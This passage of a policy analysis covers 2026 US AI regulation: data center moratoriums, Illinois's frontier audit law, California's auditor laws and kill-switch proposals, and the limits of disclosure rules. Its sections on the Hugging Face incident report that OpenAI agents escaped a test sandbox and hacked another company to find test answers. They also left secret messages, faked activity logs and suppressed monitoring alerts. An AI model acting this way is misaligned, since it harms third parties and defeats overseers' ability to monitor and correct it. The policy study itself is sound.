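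A 25-megawatt site could hold roughly 18,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in a little over five months, or sooner with newer chips. These towns have thus come fairly close to limiting compute in a single building, but a developer can build in the next county or connect several sites.

The voters' concerns were mostly local. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that an organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida said people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time. The electorate was also small. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that about 266,000 people voted on the local measures and 77% of them favored restrictions. That averages fewer than 6,000 votes per measure.

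### Do the local limits slow AI?

Local moratoriums on data centers have barely delayed US projects so far. SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 of these temporary bans against the records of individual projects and found only three projects likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The three account for about 2.3 gigawatts, or 6% of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027.

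Most data center moratoriums only stop officials from accepting new applications, so they don't affect projects that already have permission. Some expire before a developer needs its next permit, and others don't cover the land where data centers are planned. Michigan's 45 moratoriums affect almost none of the planned data center capacity, and a Google campus there is on land already zoned for data processing. Brownsville, Texas, removed the land where SpaceX plans a data center from its city limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't apply.

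The research group Data Center Watch reports a larger effect, with local opposition blocking or delaying $68 billion of projects between April and June 2026. The two findings are compatible if many of those projects were at an early stage and would not have opened by 2027. Opposition may then matter more for later years, although a developer refused in one town can often try another. National Law Review notes that new limits could raise rents at existing data centers by reducing new competition. Companies that already have permits may therefore gain from the limits.

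Shortages of electricity and equipment limit data center construction much more than moratoriums do. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm SynMax that completions in 2027 will reach only the low 20s of gigawatts, mainly because developers can't get power. The gap between that forecast and SemiAnalysis's is several times the capacity that moratoriums delay.

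### Who pays, and how soon anyone benefits

New York Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to the version of the RAISE Act that dropped the ban on unsafe releases, but in July 2026 she paused environmental permits for larger data centers by executive order. The pause has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity, according to Davis and Olson. Both the ban and the pause could stop a company from doing something profitable. But residents who worry about a data center can look at their own electricity bills, while nobody can point to a catastrophe that a release ban prevented. The comparison is imperfect because public anger about data centers grew sharply between the two decisions. American communities passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025.

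Local and national limits also burden different people. A town that rejects a data center gives up some tax revenue and jobs, but its residents can still use AI models trained elsewhere. A national compute limit would affect everyone who wants better models or has invested in them. Local limits thus fit James Q. Wilson's account of how a policy's politics depend on whom it burdens and whom it benefits.

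State legislators, who have to weigh effects on the whole state, have been more cautious than towns. By August 2026, 15 states had tried to impose data center moratoriums and only New York's had taken effect, according to BGR's *Why Are So Many US States Trying To Ban Data Centers?*. Maine's legislature passed one that would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project already under development, according to Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*.

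A restriction adopted because of power bills may also be dropped once somebody else pays them. In November the US Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centers. Meta has signed a power agreement that the utility company Entergy says will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Such deals could satisfy many of the people who voted for limits without reducing AI development. The Trump administration similarly relaxed its chip controls in return for a share of Nvidia's sales.

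Texas may show how far local concerns can restrict data centers. One of the SemiAnalysis report's authors said the firm would worry about a strict statewide moratorium, in Texas for example, that blocked even projects with their own power supply. Governor Greg Abbott had already told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data centers, a pause not included in the audit's 2.3 gigawatts. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approvals and construction. If she can impose one that lasts, it could slow frontier development more than any AI safety law enacted so far.

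## When do costly requirements pass?

Voters restricted data centers over the objections of some very rich companies. Illinois legislators also imposed a costly requirement on frontier developers, but two of those developers supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, the first US state law to require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers. Legislators in California and New York had dropped compulsory audits from their bills in 2025.

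### What Illinois requires

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, according to Shaw Local. All five opponents were Republicans. The House passed the bill 110–0 the following week (Schweikert 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's SB 53, but the audit requirement is new. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may read the developer's unredacted framework and anything else the audit reasonably requires, though the developer can restrict this reading to its own premises and forbid notes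 or copies.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and model reports, explains any material deviation, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Officials have a right only to the redacted copy. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the full report.

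Whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From that date, each large developer must also file a yearly statement of its ownership and contacts, and pay its share of what the state spends on administering the law. Illinois has therefore moved most of the fiscal cost onto the companies. An earlier bill by the same Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, would have set up a consortium to develop a public computing cloud called ILCompute, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). The public cloud did not become law, and SB 315 leaves it out while requiring audits that companies pay for, though legislators may simply have wanted a narrower bill.

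OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of SB 315, while trade groups objected mainly to the audit. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called it an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak because the audit applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million audit would cost them less than 0.2% of that revenue. Kudon's better point was that $500 million may be a modest sum for an AI company in the future. Mondaq cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though one company can train many of them.

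TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in an early version of the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Legislators responded by requiring auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with technical experts in frontier safety. NetChoice, in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), asked them to remove the audits or first commission a study of whether qualified auditors exist. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that lawmakers had already looked into this and found small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the work.

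### How much did concessions lower the price?

The law firm Akerman called SB 315 "intentionally modest". Legislators delayed the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028 in amendments that drew on requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the nonprofit Secure AI. The delay saves each developer the price of one audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $1 million or more for a thorough review. The extra year may be worth more than that to developers, because Congress could override the law before the audits begin.

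An audit requirement that covers few companies costs the industry little in total, although it doesn't make the audit cheaper for any one company. If ten developers each bought a $1 million audit every year, the industry would pay $10 million a year.

The auditor's limited task probably saves developers much more. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI policy director, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a developer could take every step it promised and pass the audit, and its model could still be too risky to release. The audit also happens once a year instead of before each release, so it can't hold up a launch. Suppose an auditor had to approve every model, and a developer with revenue of $10 billion a quarter released four models a year. If each approval took a week and cost the developer 1% of that week's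 revenue, the delays would cost about $31 million a year, roughly 30 times the price of the audit.

The auditor checks compliance with a section that bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it has to consider whether the developer's public claims are true. But the duty to report incidents is in a different section, so a developer that hid a serious incident might still pass the audit.

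The penalties also limit what the mandate can cost. A developer that hires no auditor faces a fine of at most $1 million the first time, about the price of a thorough audit, and at most $3 million after that. A company that cared only about money would have little reason to buy the first audit.

But low cost can't be the whole explanation. The audits in SB 53 were similarly limited in scope and would have started two years later than Illinois's, yet legislators removed them to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

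The developers' position had changed by 2026. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but it supported SB 315 while legislators were still debating it. By then California and New York already required safety frameworks, so the audit was the main new cost. OpenAI also hoped that similar state laws would become the basis for a federal law, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". California is home to several of the largest AI companies, so its legislators may also have worried more than Illinois's about driving them away.

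OpenAI's support for state audits had limits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), published nine days after Pritzker signed SB 315, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, counted independent audits among the core elements of a good state law. But he also warned states against "mission creep" and argued that federal experts should handle highly technical reviews. OpenAI was thus willing to pay an auditor to check its compliance with its own framework, but did not want a state to judge its models.

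### California regulates auditors before requiring audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires a frontier developer to hire one. SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with Californian law. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer these audits. Auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years.

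Most of the new compliance cost therefore falls on auditors. A developer that never buys an audit pays nothing. But if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, having had an audit under SB 813 is relevant though not conclusive, according to Mondaq. A developer that expects expensive lawsuits might find that protection worth more than the fee.

California has started to build what NetChoice said Illinois lacked, a way to tell who is qualified to audit a frontier developer. Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors. No Californian law yet makes a frontier developer submit its safety framework to an outside check. California's approach costs developers less now, but it weakens one of the best arguments against a later mandate.

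Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also asked state agencies and outside experts to consider several costlier measures:

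- placing independent verifiers inside developers' labs
- having outsiders verify safety frameworks and risk reports
- requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch", and regular checks that it works
- making developers report more cases in which they lose control of a model

CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out that the order does not itself require a kill switch, a requirement Newsom had vetoed in SB 1047. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm after AI agents escaped their test environments that summer.

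The experts' recommendations, published on 18 November, go further than SB 1047. They would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous model, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). They would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A cap could stop a developer from doing research it considers essential, so it would be among the costliest requirements any American state has considered.

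These are still only proposals for legislators, who return on 7 December. Newsom risks little by promoting them, because he leaves office in January and is widely expected to run for president. His successor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign the bills and deal with the companies' reaction. Becerra has promised to move quickly with legislators on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", and voters can hold him to that.

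The experts also suggest paying for CalCompute, the public computing cluster that still has no funding, through a surcharge on auditors' fees. This would spare the state budget but probably raise very little. If ten developers each spent $1 million a year on audits, a 10% surcharge would bring in $1 million. It would also slightly discourage thorough audits, since the surcharge would rise with the fee.

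### Why child safety got a mandate first

California's legislature did require independent audits in 2026, but of chatbots that children use as companions. The bill, SB 1119, also requires age checks, risk assessments, parental controls and safeguards against harmful content, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that Newsom signed "Adam's Law", which has very similar provisions and is probably the same measure.

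The name presumably refers to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI in 2025 after his suicide. A bereaved parent can testify to legislators about what a chatbot wrote to a child, but an engineered pandemic that hasn't happened has no victims who could testify.

Auditors can also test child safety fairly directly. An auditor can pose as a 13-year-old, bring up self-harm and see how the chatbot responds, then repeat the test a thousand times. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is harder, because the auditor needs rare expertise and perhaps classified information, and still has to guess what a determined user could achieve. And a rule about children's chatbots applies to products already on sale, so opponents can't easily argue that it would help China overtake American research.

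OpenAI had already built stronger default protections and break reminders into its chatbot for teenagers, so it had reason to expect moderate costs. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter of 28 August that it "strongly supports" the bill. Companies with fewer protections would have to change more.

Lawmakers don't always put child safety first, though. In May, NetChoice testified against both the audits and the child-safety provisions in Illinois's SB 315, and the enacted law contains the audits but not the child-safety provisions.

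### Do disasters open a brief chance to legislate?

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately. A law becomes likely when all three come together in what Kingdon called a "policy window". A crisis or an election can open the window, but it usually closes before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so people who want a law need to have a proposal ready.

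Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied how sudden, rare and harmful events, which Birkland called "focusing events", draw attention to a problem. It examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. An event's effect depended partly on whether an organised group was ready to use it to argue for change. Scientists and engineers pressed for better policy after each earthquake, while the comparable community for hurricanes was weaker.

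The Oil Pollution Act is a good example of a costly law that a disaster made possible. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Act in August 1990. The Act required new tankers to have double hulls, which was expensive, but gave owners until as late as 2015 to retire their existing single-hulled ships, which made the law easier for the industry to bear.

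California in 2026 fits Kingdon's theory quite well. When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face during a test, proposed solutions already existed. Legislators had introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in 2025, and the idea of a kill switch was two years old. Lehane used Kingdon's term in the title of his September post, which endorsed both bills along with SB 1119. He wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

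OpenAI had already asked for a stronger SB 53 on 21 August. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that try to evade a developer's own security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face incident had not triggered SB 53's reporting duties, and Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks 18 days before OpenAI's request.

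OpenAI asked California for a costly requirement. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI had by then taken on much of that cost voluntarily, so a legal duty would mainly add to its rivals' costs. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the article, doubted that all of those rivals could absorb the added cost. OpenAI could be motivated by both safety and competition, since a developer that has slowed down for safety has an interest in making its competitors slow down too.

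The duty would also have been narrow. It might not have covered a model that escaped and copied itself onto a server it had rented, if the model didn't touch anyone's confidential information. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and legislators do not seem to have acted on it. Four weeks later, Newsom was still asking, in his order, for advice on how to make such incidents reportable.

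In the more than four months since the Hugging Face disclosure, there have been two laws on auditors, an executive order and a set of recommendations, but no new state law that makes a frontier developer do anything costly. It is too early to call this a failure. The Oil Pollution Act took almost 17 months, and California's legislature had only about six weeks between the disclosure and the end of its session. An audit mandate can evidently pass without a major incident, since Illinois passed one before the disclosure. Didech mentioned a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, but neither had caused nearly as much alarm as the disclosure later did.

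### Comparing the cases

The table compares six American requirements on conditions that might explain which ones passed. "Backing" means public support from companies that would have to comply.

| Requirement | Recent incident | Identifiable victims | Few regulated companies | Backing | Costs fall later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, 2026 | Minor | Hardly | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, from 2028 | Passed |
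| California's child-safety audits, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably not | OpenAI | Unclear | Passed |
| Local data center limits, 2026 | No | Yes, nearby residents | Fairly few | No | Mostly; they affect new projects | Passed |
| SB 1047's limits on release, 2024 | No | No | Yes | Little | Only briefly | Vetoed |
| SB 53's audits, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Little | Yes, from 2030 | Removed |
| New York's release ban, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Little | Only briefly | Removed |

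Regulating only a few companies does not seem to help a costly requirement pass. All three requirements that failed would have applied to only a few companies, which fits Mancur Olson's point that a small group with a lot at stake organises easily. Delaying the start date isn't enough either, since SB 53's audit requirement had the longest delay and did not pass. A delay may still have helped in Illinois, where legislators added a year during negotiations.

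Company backing and identifiable victims better explain which costly requirements pass. Every requirement that passed had at least one of them, and every one that failed had neither. A costly measure can pass without company support if voters can see who is suffering, as the data center limits did, or with hardly any identifiable victims if major developers support it, as Illinois's audits did.

Six cases are far too few to establish this. There are 20 ways to pick which three of six requirements passed, so a rule that predicts three successes has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the results by luck. Five conditions give 25 simple rules to try, counting each condition alone and each pair joined by "and" or "or". Someone who tried them all could easily find one that fits by accident. Several entries in the table also depend on judgement.

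Timing is a simpler explanation that fits just as well. All three successes came in 2026, and all three failures came earlier. In between, models became much more capable and the public became more worried. Legislators might have passed Illinois's audits in 2026 even if OpenAI had opposed them.

Companies also back some requirements partly because they cost little. OpenAI and Anthropic supported an audit that can't delay a release, and might well have opposed one that could. Of the three requirements that passed, only the data center limits clearly forbid something companies want to do. The shutdown power Becerra has promised would be a better test, since it has no identifiable victims yet and could cost a developer billions. If it passes despite developers' opposition, the past year's incidents and rising public concern probably matter more than company support.

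## Do disclosure and procedural rules reduce risk?

The requirements that pass most easily make companies publish documents, report incidents or follow their own plans, but a document doesn't make a model safer by itself. A disclosure rule reduces risk only if the company produces the information, the information is accurate, it reaches someone who can act on it, and that person's action, or the company's fear of it, changes what the company does.

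A rule works only if all four of these conditions hold. If each has a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the rule has a 24% chance of working. If three have a 90% chance and the fourth has a 10% chance, the rule has about a 7% chance of working, and making the first three certain would raise that only to 10%.

Procedural rules can also reduce risk without the involvement of outsiders. An engineer who has to write down how the company would contain a dangerous model may discover that the company couldn't do it. This effect may be valuable, but it is hard to observe, and most research on disclosure doesn't measure it.

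### SB 53's first serious test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an isolated environment. Agents running on the models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. They took 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

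SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face intrusion |
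|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or injury | Nobody died or was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

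Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the three kinds that require actual harm, but the deception category is harder to judge. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through its elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and could not tell from the public record whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow had testified, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had let in to investigate, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings strengthen the case for deception.

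The exception for tests in California's AI law covers a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exception when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest requirement to meet. OpenAI could argue that stealing test answers is a long way from causing $1 billion in damage. The state could reply that the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. That reply seems at least as strong as OpenAI's argument, but no court has considered either. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing described the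 law as covering only deaths, injuries and damage above $1 billion. It left out deception, the one category that might have applied.

The definition is also circular. A developer must report deception only if it shows increased catastrophic risk, but officials often need a report before anyone can judge whether it does. Until then, the developer decides, and its lawyers have a strong incentive to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

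The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair point about ordinary break-ins, since reports of them could overwhelm a small office. But legislators could easily write a rule that covers a model hacking another company on its own and excludes a stolen employee password. Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has a good case, because that bill's definition included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

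A compulsory report would have given the state little information anyway. It needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The public has no right to see it. OpenAI announced the intrusion 12 days after it began, while the law would have allowed 15 days from discovery. SB 53 could have added little to what OpenAI volunteered, but it would matter much more when the victim notices nothing and the developer keeps quiet.

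### What came out voluntarily

Outsiders know a fair amount about what the agents did but much less about what OpenAI knew. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the problem. Officials in other states had to rely on much the same record. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, although the model was in an internal test.

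OpenAI's disclosure nevertheless led a rival to change how it tested its models. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the company had responded by searching about 141,000 of its test logs, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). It found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems through internet access that should have been closed. Anthropic then stopped running evaluations with open internet access while it built better monitoring.

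All four conditions held here. The information was accurate enough to be useful, and it reached a competitor's safety team, which knew where to look and had the authority to stop the tests. A rival's engineers may be the best readers of disclosures about technical failures, though public discussion of disclosure tends to focus on customers and regulators. Such cases can also easily go unnoticed. If each of the three cases was in a single log, an auditor who checked 1,000 logs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them.

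OpenAI changed its practices too. John Lindsay, who works on its security strategy, said at the hearing that the company had halted the relevant tests and completely redesigned its testing environment. These changes are substantial, but SB 53 deserves little of the credit because they followed a public embarrassment and an intrusion that the victim had discovered.

### The attorney general turns to older laws

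Lecher reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation in September. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under two general laws that long predate SB 53. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other concerns public nuisances, which affect a whole community or a considerable number of people.

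California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

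Bonta called the hack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that these were losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Bonta's wording makes them sound like 80 similar attacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

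If the figure of 80 is roughly right, it gives some idea of how much SB 53's definition may leave out. Bonta's office learned the figure during an investigation in which it had subpoena power. He alleges that even then OpenAI mostly supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a quarter takes in that much in about five minutes. The total could be much higher, because California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices.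 Changing its practices would probably cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

SB 53's maximum fine per violation is 400 times that of the older laws, and SB 53 might apply if OpenAI's published framework included the policies the company allegedly broke. But the older laws don't depend on a definition of catastrophic risk, and they let a judge order a company to change its conduct.

The lawsuit suggests that published frameworks could be useful as evidence. Part of Bonta's case compares what OpenAI told the public with what it allegedly did, and requiring a company to publish a framework gives prosecutors more statements to compare with its conduct, even if no customer reads the framework. The requirement also gives the company a reason to write vaguely.

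Companies that honestly report failures face a similar problem. In the complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Arnold and Llerena had warned that, while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A broad legal duty to report would reduce this disadvantage because it would apply to every developer.

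### SB 53 in operation

The law's other duties have applied for eleven months, but outsiders know little about how well they work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted something like this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which pointed out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance.

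Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a note for company lawyers, reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services had still not released its official reporting system after the law took effect, although its website told developers whom to contact.

The duty to follow a framework has a different weakness, which is that the developer can change the framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain dangers, KQED reported in July. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes and justifies such a change to its framework has to obey only the weaker text afterwards, so the law can expose a retreat without preventing it. Exposure is enough only if someone imposes consequences on the company, and these companies evidently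 judged that they could withstand the criticism.

By 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators its first anonymised summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text on CounselStack. A total of zero could mean that developers had no serious incidents, that they failed to report them or that the definition excluded them, though OpenAI's alleged admission makes the first explanation unlikely.

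Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy, a more modest aim than preventing a catastrophe. Frameworks and model reports give researchers something to compare. But the most important evidence in the law's first year came from a hacked company, a voluntary announcement, invited investigators and a lawsuit under older laws.

### New York City's hiring audits

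New York City began enforcing an AI disclosure rule, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

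The researchers could not conclude that every employer that published nothing was breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer can keep a person nominally in charge, conclude that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that is violating the law or one that has no such tool.

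Nearly all the published audits met a common rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools, which would mean the law worked well. Or they may have kept the tools and decided that the law didn't cover them. The published audits don't show which explanation is right.

The city's enforcement was weak. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found that the responsible department relied on complaints and received only two in two years. When state auditors called the city's information line about hiring tools, 75% of their calls did not reach the right department. City officials found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

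The "fire-alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz describe relies on affected people to notice violations and complain. An applicant who never receives a notice is unlikely to know that an algorithm was involved, so the employers that disclose least also attract the fewest complaints. Frontier AI laws should be easier to enforce in one respect, since officials can check a dozen developers individually. But SB 53's incident reporting shares a flaw with the hiring rule, in that the regulated company is the first to judge whether the rule applies.

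### Publishing less, and publishing the unverifiable

Companies may publish less over time if no law requires them to continue. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, models and effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

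Part of the fall in the index may come from changes in its indicators and the companies it covers. The fall still supports Anthropic's argument for SB 53, that voluntary openness may not last under competition. The index is weaker evidence about safety because it measures what companies publish, not whether those that publish more behave better.

It can also be impossible to tell whether published information is true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) examines rules such as a Californian law that makes developers post summaries of their training data. Someone who can only query the finished model can't find out whether the people in the data consented, or whether the developer left a source out of its summary. Even accurate summaries may not serve their purpose. For example, a statement that a dataset contains personal information doesn't tell any particular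 person whether it contains theirs.

Safety tests on released models are somewhat easier to check because outside researchers can repeat some of them. They can't repeat tests on a model that only the developer's staff can use, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face incident.

### Restaurants, tap water and toxic chemicals

Researchers have had better opportunities to measure the effects of older disclosure rules. In Los Angeles County, for example, restaurants began displaying letter grades from their health inspections in January 1998. Cities within the county made display compulsory at different times, and Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used those differences to measure the effects. They found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, they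 also found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%.

Daniel Ho studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). In San Diego almost every restaurant got an A, and in New York a restaurant's grade was a poor guide to its next inspection. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined Los Angeles in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so hospital admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other southern California counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

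The later study removes most of the evidence that the grades prevented illness. Inspection scores did rise, but either cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors could explain that. Anyone who evaluates an AI safety law could repeat the mistake made about the outbreak. If legislators pass a law after a summer with unusually many incidents and the next summer has fewer, the law will look successful whether or not it had any effect.

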